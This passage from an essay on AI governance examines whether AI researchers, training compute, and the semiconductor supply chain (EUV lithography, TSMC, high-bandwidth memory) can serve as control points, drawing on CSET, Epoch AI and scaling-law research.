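Training a leading researcher is slow. Gagné thought in 2018 that new university courses would need at least three or four years to relieve the shortage, and a doctorate often takes longer. Universities were also short of teachers, partly because companies were hiring them away. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that applications to Berkeley's doctoral programme in electrical engineering and computer science rose from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, but the entering class grew only from 10 to 38. Across the United States, the number of doctoral students in computer science hardly changed over roughly the same period.

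The shortage of top researchers could last for years, but a government that wanted more of them could fund more training places. Unlike fissile material, researchers can pass on their skills, and one professor can train dozens of researchers in a career. Better tools also increase the number of people who can do the work. Software libraries such as Google's TensorFlow automated parts of it, and Zwetsloot and colleagues noted that companies could therefore hire programmers with less specialised skill. Meta-learning has a similar effect because it automates some of an engineer's design work.

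China set out to increase its own supply of AI researchers. In 2018 its education ministry planned 50 new AI institutions by 2020. The *China Artificial Intelligence Talent Training Report*, a white paper by Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Baidu that CSET translated, urged universities and companies to train more people together to reduce the country's dependence on others. Between the NeurIPS conferences of 2019 and 2022, the share of top-tier researchers with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%, and the share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. Both increases are much larger than the sampling error, which MacroPolo put at about 7%. Only 42% of researchers in the 2022 sample worked outside their home country, down 13 percentage points from 2019.

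AI researchers lack most of the properties that made uranium controllable. Outsiders can identify many of them, and before 2023 no advanced AI project could do without them. But researchers can change employers, work remotely and pass on what they know without losing it. They also have rights, so no decent government could lock them away for decades as it can plutonium. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets everyone leave any country, including their own, subject to narrow exceptions such as national security. Governments also cannot easily separate harmless skills from dangerous ones, since a person who can train a model for medical research can usually train one for something else.

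### What researchers said they lacked

In 2022 CSET asked AI researchers how much talent mattered compared with computing power. The resulting report, *"The Main Resource is the Human"* (2023), led by Micah Musser, is the best evidence from the period in favour of talent. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results more fully.

The survey drew on a list of 27,172 authors with American affiliations who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, plus 3,894 people in industry found through LinkedIn data. It ran mainly in June and July 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, under 2% of the people on the lists. Of those who finished it, 67% worked in universities, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

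The researchers asked each person to think of the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, and to rate how important various things had been to its success. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills "very" or "extremely" important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. The researchers also asked what people would do first if the budget of their current project doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would buy more or better compute.

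The budget question is the more useful of the two because a spending priority shows what people think they lack. Almost everyone will say that skill was important to their best work, whether or not skill is in short supply. The respondents also reported rejecting or abandoning projects for lack of data or staff more often than for lack of compute, although 76% had at least sometimes had to revise a project because they lacked compute.

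CSET concluded that compute "cannot be viewed as an all-purpose lever" for AI progress and that limits on it would affect some kinds of research much more than others. The evidence supports this well for AI research as a whole, but less well for the few projects that a controller would most want to restrict. The people who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that compute constrained the large general-purpose models. Musser argued in The Hill that policy should respond to the whole field and "not just to a few important but anomalous language models". This is sound advice for supporting research, but those models may be the ones that matter for control.

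The respondents' views of history support the same conclusion. Of those surveyed, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress, and 32% strongly agreed that more researchers had. Only 40% strongly agreed that compute would drive progress over the next decade, while 53% expected better algorithms to do so. Better algorithms had come from people, so this was partly a forecast that talent would matter more.

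### Talent in 2025 and 2026

Employers still behaved in 2025 as if a few people were extremely hard to replace. In June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a description that Meta disputed. The New York Times reported in July that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, which is over thirty times as much per year as OpenAI's top researcher received in 2016. Pay is probably this high partly because a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips gains a lot from someone who can use them slightly better. If so, the same person would be worth much less to a laboratory without that much compute.

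The Chinese government had begun to guard AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not travel freely and that its parent company was holding passports. Such measures may keep expertise in a country, but they give other governments no way to deprive that country of it. They also require a state willing to restrict its own citizens' movements.

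DeepSeek's staffing weakens the case for American visas as a control point. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on the company's papers. Only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution, and more than half had never left China to study or work, so an earlier visa ban would not have affected most of them.

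America was nonetheless keeping most of the Chinese researchers it already had. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who came from China and were working at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. Because one person who leaves can start a leading company, a 10% loss is much more serious than it would be if researchers were interchangeable.

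All of this assumes that people do the research. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company measured this itself, using its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic needs a quarter fewer researchers, because it may do more research instead. But even a rough version of this trend would weaken talent as a control point. A company that could not hire enough specialists could run more copies of a capable model, up to the limit set by its chips.

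## How rising training compute changed the argument

In 2016 Scherer conceded that AI would be easier to regulate if advanced systems turned out to need supercomputers. By 2018 the leading systems were moving toward that point. Developers could no longer build them on ordinary hardware, which also weakened the claim that nobody could observe AI development. But methods were improving too, so any given ability took less compute to achieve each year.

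### Measuring the growth

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the first widely read measurement of training compute in May 2018, in an OpenAI post now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* but better known as "AI and Compute". They estimated how much arithmetic went into training 15 prominent systems, using one of two methods. If a paper described the network fully, they counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips achieved a third of that peak.

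Amodei and Hernandez could estimate AlexNet's training compute by both methods. Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the chip method gave 0.0058, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP either way. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) They aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, but an error of that size matters little next to the growth they found. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. At the two-year doubling of Moore's law, it would have risen about sixfold over the same five years.

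Faster chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. Mostly, researchers found ways to use more chips at once, and their employers were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight graphics processors. OpenAI believed that by 2018 the largest training runs used hardware that cost several million dollars to buy.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with 123 systems going back to 1952 and found slower growth. The last column shows each doubling time as growth per year.

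| Source | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All, 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale, late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to in the table. When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. OpenAI's measurement was about right for its period, but the period was unusual. From late 2015 a few large companies began training systems that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as their contemporaries, which steepened any trend line that spanned the jump. Afterwards the biggest runs grew more slowly, and GPT-3 in 2020 needed only about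 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues had only 16 large systems and were not confident that these formed a separate trend. A doubling time of about six months is the safer summary.

Even at the slowest of the modern rates, training compute grew much faster than the price of computing fell. According to CSET's *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), the compute that a dollar could buy doubled every three to five years over the 2010s. At one doubling every four years, a dollar buys about 1.2 times as much each year. The cost of training a leading system would therefore have risen between twofold and 3.6-fold a year, despite the savings that Joy had counted on.

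### What one training run takes

The rule of thumb for a language model's training compute, six operations per weight per token, can be written as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, process the token. The other four go into working out how to adjust the weight.

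For GPT-3 this comes to 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives 3.14 × 10^23 because it uses a more precise count of 174.6 billion weights.

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip released in 2020, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second at the reduced precision that suits machine learning. At an assumed 40% of that peak, it performs about 1.08 × 10^19 operations a day. Training GPT-3 would then take about 29,000 chip-days, which is a thousand chips running for a month or one chip running for 80 years. AlexNet took 11 card-days on two gaming cards. GPT-3 would have needed some 9,600 years on those two cards, even if it had fitted in their memory. Lohn and Musser cite an experiment that reached 163 trillion operations per second on A100s, and at that speed GPT-3 would take 22,000 chip-days. They considered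 $4.6 million a realistic estimate of its training cost.

Three people with gaming cards could no longer build the leading general-purpose models, but they could still do a great deal else. Amodei and Hernandez listed important results that had used very little compute, among them the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet, and GPT-3 took 40,000 times as much as the transformer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, trained for a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips, which Lohn and Musser priced at tens of thousands of dollars. A cap on very large training runs could have stopped GPT-3, but it would not have affected AlphaFold or the invention of the transformer.

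### Why developers kept spending

Companies would not have kept buying more compute without some reason to expect a return. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied one. They trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. If a developer has enough text and chooses the size of the model well, the loss follows a power law:

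L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050,

where C is the training compute and C_c is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an improvement of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million. Those are poor returns, but they were dependable. The relationship held across eight orders of magnitude, so a company could forecast what a larger run would achieve before paying for it.

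Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times bigger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years, building larger and larger models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

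Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that the advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that as compute (C) increases, model size (N) and the amount of training text (D) should grow at about the same rate, N ∝ C^0.5 and D ∝ C^0.5. They traced part of the error to the schedule for shrinking the adjustments to a model's weights during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule however long a model trained, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Many of the earlier models had also been very small.

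Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This compares only two runs at that scale, but the difference is large, and Chinchilla also did better on most of the other tests.

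They described the loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because language is not completely predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered the data points from a published chart and found that DeepMind's constants did not fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the printed values worse. Taken literally, the constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per weight, though Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which are consistent with the ratio of 20.

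GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. By the corrected formula, a developer could have reached the same loss with about 40% less compute by training a model of 41 billion weights on 780 billion tokens. These figures are approximate because DeepMind's constants are specific to the text it trained on. Developers could make this saving with the same chips and the same kind of network once they knew how to balance model size and training text, which Hoffmann and colleagues published openly.

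### AI has no critical mass

A chain reaction dies out if there is less fissile material than the critical mass. Designers can reduce the critical mass by compressing the metal or surrounding it with a reflector, but only so far. Under the scaling laws, by contrast, loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, and no point on the curve marks the start of danger. The compute needed to reach a given loss also keeps falling as algorithms become more efficient.

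In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much the compute needed for one task had fallen. They retrained a series of image-recognition networks, stopped each as soon as it matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and counted the operations. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, a halving every 16 months. It made 22 times fewer passes through the images and did half the arithmetic in each pass. Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same seven years. The two gains multiply, so together they would have made training to that accuracy nearly 500 times cheaper.

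The figure of 44 is uncertain. Smoothing one training setting often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, and the figure would have been 30 if AlexNet's builders had stopped training when extra passes no longer helped much. Efficiency improved at different rates on other tasks, rising 61-fold in three years for machine translation. Hernandez and Brown thought their method probably understated progress, because it measures gains only after a system first achieves a given result, and the largest gains may come before that.

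In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues later made a similar estimate for language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is often rounded to a threefold reduction per year. After four years at that rate, the same capability needs 1/81 as much compute. The table applies the estimates to the 29,000 chip-days needed to train GPT-3.

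| Rate of improvement | Factor per year | Reduction after four years | A100 chip-days for GPT-3's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the interval | 1.8 | 10-fold | 2,900 |
| Central estimate | 2.7 | 52-fold | 560 |
| Usual rounding | 3 | 81-fold | 360 |
| Fast end of the interval | 6.3 | 1,600-fold | 18 |

A single server with eight A100s completes 360 chip-days of work in 45 days. At unchanged rental prices, the $4.6 million would fall to about $57,000, close to what the Brown University students estimated their copy of GPT-2 cost in 2019. In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the rate at about sixfold a year, again with a wide margin of error. Over four years that compounds to a factor of 1,296, which is near the bottom row.

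These rates may not apply to small projects. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the savings depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for a training run of 10^16 FLOP it might have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give. Most of the measured gain at large scale came from two changes. The larger was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and most of the rest came from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the scaling law. Small projects have therefore gained much less from better methods than large ones. The steady annual rate also looks like an average over a few discoveries, and similar discoveries may not come at regular intervals.

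### Whether the growth could last

If the growth in compute had been about to end, a control point based on very large training runs would have lost much of its appeal. Methods would have kept improving while the leaders' compute stopped growing, and everyone else would have caught up. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth could continue. Lohn and Musser gave the fullest answer, and they thought compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months for a few more years at most.

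Their first reason was cost. By October 2022, a model on the trend line would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American fusion laboratory. By June 2026, it would cost more than the whole American economy produces in a year. The trend grows so fast that even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would slip only to May 2027.

They also doubted that there would be enough chips. They estimated that roughly 35 million AI processors entered data centres each year, and that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend line would have occupied every processor in every data centre for three years. The last obstacle was coordinating the processors. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 model with 530 billion weights, was spread across 280 processors, and at that scale processors spend much of their time passing results to one another.

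Lohn and Musser correctly suspected that the slowdown had already begun, because GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days when the trend implied 20,000. The trend also implied a model of more than a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). That is only about 29,000 petaflop/s-days, though it is eight times as much as GPT-3 used.

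The slower trend found by Sevilla and colleagues continued. Developers have largely stopped publishing their training compute, so the later figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025. If these estimates are roughly right, the compute used in the largest known training run grew some 1,600-fold in the five years after GPT-3, doubling about every six months. Lohn and Musser had expected growth to slow rather than stop, but they also advised governments to prioritize talent over outspending rivals on compute. In giving that advice, they probably assumed a sharper slowdown than the one that occurred.

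Training compute can't keep doubling every six months indefinitely, because that pace depends on budgets rising much faster than the economy. Once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, Epoch AI would expect compute to double more slowly than it did before 2010, when it doubled every 20 months.

### Leaders pull away and others still catch up

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 46 million A100 chip-days at 40% of peak performance. Newer chips reduce that number, but no small group is going to assemble that much hardware, and any group that does has to buy it from very few suppliers. Lohn and Musser worried that this would be unfair, since a few rich organisations might end up owning the models that everyone else needed for research. The same concentration helps anyone looking for a control point, because it leaves only a handful of projects to watch.

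The concentration applies only to the newest systems. CNAS expects rising costs to produce an oligopoly at the frontier while older capabilities spread quickly, and both can happen at once. Suppose a laboratory has a thousandth of the leader's compute and no prospect of getting more. If its methods improve threefold a year, it will reach the leader's present level in a little over six years. If the leader's compute grows 4.3-fold a year, the leader will by then be using nearly 10,000 times as much as it does now, so the laboratory will have fallen further behind despite gaining the capability. It could gain that capability much sooner if somebody released the weights of a comparable model.

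To keep a particular ability out of reach, such as helping someone make a weapon, a government would therefore have to keep lowering the limit on compute. At threefold a year, a cap set at GPT-3's 29,000 chip-days would have to fall to 360 after four years, and it would then apply to any university department or small company with a single good server. The decades-long argument over the IAEA's significant quantity concerns a factor of about eight. An equivalent figure for AI would be out of date by that much in less than two years.

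## How chip supply-chain research found chokepoints

The chip industry was an obvious place for a government to enforce a limit on compute. In March 2018, two months before OpenAI published its measurements of training compute, Hwang examined that industry with governance in mind, to learn who made the chips and where. He thought most writers on AI's social effects mentioned computing power only as something that had grown enough to make recent advances possible.

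Hwang concluded that hardware and its production are "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than software or data, and less able to escape regulation. Nvidia had 72.8% of the market for graphics processors in late 2017, and AMD had the rest. Both are based in Santa Clara, California, and neither owned a factory. Nvidia bought many of its chips from TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC had 59% of worldwide foundry sales, and the next largest foundry had 11%.

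Governments had already used this concentration. The United States required exporters to get approval before selling very fast computers to certain countries, and in 2015 it restricted sales of advanced processors to Chinese research sites linked to the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. But the US government also depended on very few suppliers. From 2004 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency arranged a guaranteed supply of trusted chips, and IBM was the only American company able to make the most advanced ones they needed. IBM then handed its factories to GlobalFoundries, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. The Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative.

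Hwang proposed using hardware alongside the codes of ethics that many groups were then drafting. He expected those codes to become harder to enforce as more people used AI. He also warned that hardware's advantage "may not be permanent", because new methods might need less compute, and advised policymakers to plan for their assumptions to prove wrong.

His market shares show that few companies made the chips, but not that no other company could. A company may have most of a market only because its product is a little cheaper, and a customer it refuses can then buy elsewhere. Finding a control point required establishing which suppliers a determined customer could not replace.

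### CSET's studies of China's dependence

Researchers at CSET studied chokepoints in the chip supply chain between 2019 and 2021, nearly always with China as the customer. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified the machines that print circuits as the main obstacle to China making its own AI chips, the processors suited to the parallel arithmetic of machine learning. He thought coordinated export controls by the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could keep China dependent on imported chips. The risks he listed included lost sales, Chinese retaliation, and equipment companies moving abroad to escape the rules, as some satellite makers had done.

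That dependence would matter little if older or more ordinary chips could do the same job. In CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, Khan and Alexander Mann compared the cost of running AI on different kinds of chip. They concluded that the substitutes were far too expensive for advanced work and urged the United States and its allies to protect their lead.

The same month, Khan and Flynn (2020) compared chipmakers' capabilities, market shares and subsidies in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a paper for CSET and the Brookings Institution. They recommended that governments deny China the equipment for making advanced chips but still allow sales of the chips themselves for peaceful commercial use.

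In the last and most detailed study, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), Khan, Mann and Peterson went through the whole industry to find which products China could not make for itself. They noted that making one chip can take more than 1,000 steps and 70 border crossings. They called China's weak points "chokepoints", meaning items necessary for advanced chips that only the United States and its allies produced. Elsewhere the word usually means a step that only one or a few suppliers can perform. A product made by ten American companies and no Chinese ones would be a chokepoint by their definition but not by the usual one, and it would be a poor place to control what American companies do.

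The table below gives their 2019 estimates by the location of companies' headquarters. The second column is each step's share of the value of all chips. The country shares in each row add up to about 100% once the countries not shown are included.

| Step | Share of value | United States | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 6% | 19% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
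| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | 0% | under 1% | 3% | 0% | under 1% |
| Factory equipment | 14.9% | 44% | under 1% | 2% | 29% | 23% | 1% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 19% | 22% | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 29% | 13% | 7% | 5% | 14% |

These shares cover every kind of chip, from car sensors to supercomputer processors, so they understate how few companies can make the advanced ones.

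### Design and design software

Designers decide what a chip should do, arrange its circuits, turn the arrangement into a physical layout and simulate the result. In 2019 two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, dominated the design of powerful graphics processors. Their only significant Chinese competitor, Jingjia Micro, had sales of $36 million in a market of $11.9 billion.

Companies in several countries designed chips only for AI. Khan and colleagues named Google, Intel, Tesla and Cerebras in the United States, Graphcore in Britain and four companies in China, and considered Huawei's Ascend 910 competitive with the leaders. But TSMC manufactured the Ascend, and Huawei licensed parts of its designs from the British company Arm. By 2026 Nvidia still led, but Google, Amazon and Huawei were designing AI chips for large-scale use. Design is therefore the easiest step for a rich newcomer to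 enter.

The newcomer would still need design software, because nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. American companies had 96% of this market. Three suppliers had dominated it for years and still did in 2026: Synopsys and Cadence in California, and Siemens EDA, an American business with a German owner. The software is indispensable even though it accounts for only 1.5% of the industry's value.

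Chip design software could be a control point even though it can be copied, because a designer also needs current information about the factory, or fab, that will make the chip. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a fab gives its customers a design kit for a particular manufacturing process. A stolen copy of the software would probably lose much of its value as fabs introduced new processes and withheld the kits.

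### Equipment and extreme ultraviolet light

A fab builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A third shines light through a patterned plate, so that the chemical dissolves where the light falls. A fourth etches the exposed pattern into the film. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers and inspects the wafer as it goes.

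American, Japanese and Dutch companies had more than 90% of the market for this equipment in 2019. By Khan's count, six companies had 78%: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. The three countries still led in 2026, although Chinese makers of etching and deposition machines had gained ground. Etching was already China's strongest area in the 2021 study, which counted only the most advanced of the etching tools as a chokepoint.

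Photolithography scanners, the machines that project the light, are the hardest to replace, because the light's wavelength limits how fine a pattern they can draw. The industry names each generation of chips by a size in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer chips, though the figure no longer measures any one part of the chip. Immersion scanners, which only ASML and Nikon made, pass 193 nm light through water to sharpen the image and can mass-produce chips down to the 7 nm generation. To mass-produce 5 nm chips, fabs needed extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which use 13.5 nm light. Only ASML made these, and Epoch AI still lists them among the industry's main chokepoints.

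An EUV scanner has about 100,000 parts and cost more than $100 million in 2019. Worldwide sales that year were $3.1 billion, which implies at most about 30 machines. Dangerous technologies have seldom depended on so few machines, all sold by one company, ASML. The Dutch government had recently declined to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China.

SMEE, China's nearest equivalent to ASML, had reportedly developed a 90 nm scanner and planned a 28 nm one for 2021 or 2022, but Chinese fabs were not using even the 90 nm scanner for mass production. Khan and colleagues pointed out that turning a working prototype into a reliable factory machine can take years.

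### Fabrication, memory and packaging

Khan and Flynn counted the companies that could make chips of each size or smaller in 2019, or planned to.

| Size | Year of first mass production | Companies worldwide | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 | 16 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 8 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 3 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 5 | 0 |
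| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | 0 |

The counts are higher than those in Gwern's 2012 essay, probably because they include planned plants and a wider range of chipmakers, but the decline is just as steep. The final count of three includes Intel, which hoped to make 5 nm chips but wasn't yet doing so. Only TSMC and South Korea's Samsung were. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could process about 6,000 wafers a month at 14 nm, or 0.2% of the world's capacity for processors and similar chips at 16 nm or below.

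Epoch AI reports that TSMC now makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) also says that companies outsourcing fabrication now usually use TSMC. Samsung and Intel still run advanced fabs, so a customer that lost access to TSMC would have alternatives, but it probably couldn't switch quickly or get as many chips.

Once a fab has finished a wafer, workers and machines cut it into chips, test them and seal them in protective packages. This is the easiest step to enter. Companies moved it to developing countries long ago because it needed a lot of labour, and 22% of the world's plants for this step were in China. But Khan and colleagues noticed that packaging was starting to limit performance, because the connections between processors and memory had improved much more slowly than the chips.

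Manufacturers have since tackled the problem by packaging AI processors together with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory, and Epoch AI considers it a chokepoint, as it does EUV machines. In 2021 Khan and colleagues thought memory design was unlikely to hold China back for long, because memory chips were easier to make than processors and Chinese companies competed well on price. Their forecast was about ordinary memory, for which it may still prove right. A list of chokepoints evidently needs frequent revision, because engineers can create a new chokepoint within five years.

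### Why so few companies keep up

The rising cost of fabs is part of the explanation, as Gwern had argued. According to CSET's *Analysts Believe That a Single TSMC 5nm Wafer Costs $17,000*, a fab required an investment of $11,220 for each wafer it could process per year at 16 or 12 nm, and $16,746 at 5 nm. A plant that processed 50,000 wafers a month would have cost about $6.7 billion at 16 or 12 nm and $10 billion at 5 nm. A company can recover that much only by selling enormous numbers of chips, so each generation has room for fewer companies.

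Money alone was not enough for SMIC to catch up. Its subsidies between 2014 and 2018 exceeded 40% of its revenue, compared with roughly 1% to 3% for Intel, Samsung and TSMC, yet it remained about five years behind. Drawing on expert interviews and CSET's analysis, Khan argued that China mainly lacked the know-how engineers acquire by doing the work, and was less constrained by access to blueprints, products to take apart or funding. MacKenzie and Spinardi had found the same kind of tacit knowledge among weapon designers. A company can gain some of it by hiring people who have it. Khan and Flynn reported that SMIC had hired perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan's chip industry, and Hwang noted that two of TSMC's former research leaders had joined it in 2017. Khan could not say how long China would need to acquire the rest.

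Each leading company also relies on other companies that are nearly as hard to replace. ASML buys the mirrors for its EUV machines from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany, and much of the early research took place in the United States. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to help pay for developing the machines they would later buy. A country that wants its own advanced chips therefore has to reproduce a whole set of suppliers, and each supplier needs demanding customers to learn from. China's fabs preferred imported equipment because it worked better, so Chinese toolmakers got less practice.

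Khan predicted that China would rely on American and allied equipment for at least another decade, until about 2029. So far, his forecast has held for EUV. Khan and Flynn thought the forecast might fail because the leaders slow down as transistors become harder to shrink, which gives a subsidised follower a chance to catch up.

### What it costs to use the wrong chips

Khan and Mann argued that neither chips from older factories nor the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, though both are plentiful, are a practical substitute for advanced AI chips. Advanced chips have smaller transistors, which switch faster and use less electricity. AI chips also devote their transistors to performing many identical, low-precision calculations at once, whereas general-purpose processors have to handle a wide range of tasks.

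*Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), a summary of the same research, quantified the two advantages. Over a three-year working life, chips made with state-of-the-art technology (16 nm or smaller) were at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology. For training AI, a specialised design was another 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as an ordinary one. The combined advantage was 100 to 10,000 times.

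Training GPT-3 probably cost $4.6 million. These ratios suggest that, roughly, it would have cost at least $46 million with old AI chips, which many governments and companies could have paid. With old general-purpose chips, it would have cost between $460 million and $46 billion and taken far longer. Losing access to advanced chips is therefore expensive but not an absolute barrier, and the added cost depends heavily on how old the replacement chips are.

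Khan and Mann of CSET estimated the cost of manufacturing a hypothetical graphics processor with 90.7 billion transistors, about six times as many as an Nvidia P100. A foundry would charge $238 to make it at 5 nm and $331 to make the same number of transistors at 16 or 12 nm. The difference is only 39% because the newer wafers hold six times as many such chips but cost over four times as much. The gap widens as the chips run, since older ones use more electricity. But a country that could make its own 16 nm chips in quantity would be much closer to the leaders than one limited to 90 nm, where Khan thought China would eventually end up without foreign lithography.

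This helps to explain why Khan and Flynn wanted to control lithography equipment for 45 nm and below, even though leading AI chips needed 16 nm or better. The 45 nm limit would have kept China far enough behind for the cost penalty to be severe, but it would also have affected many chips unrelated to advanced AI. Khan and Flynn estimated that China's share of the world's fab capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6% as its existing machines wore out. If each plant is weighted by how advanced its chips are, China's share would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

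The cost comparison gave governance researchers a way to decide which chips mattered. They had lacked one in 2018, when Brundage and colleagues wondered whether a survey of the world's computing power should include games consoles. If ordinary chips are hundreds of times less efficient for training AI, regulators can ignore nearly all of them. In 2019, only 8.5% of the world's chipmaking capacity was advanced enough for state-of-the-art AI chips, and most of that was used to make other products.

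### Weaponized interdependence

Khan's 2019 paper cited a general theory of why concentration gives some governments power over others, from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). The two political scientists observed that companies build international networks for efficiency, and that efficient networks tend to route most traffic through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut an opponent out (the "chokepoint effect").

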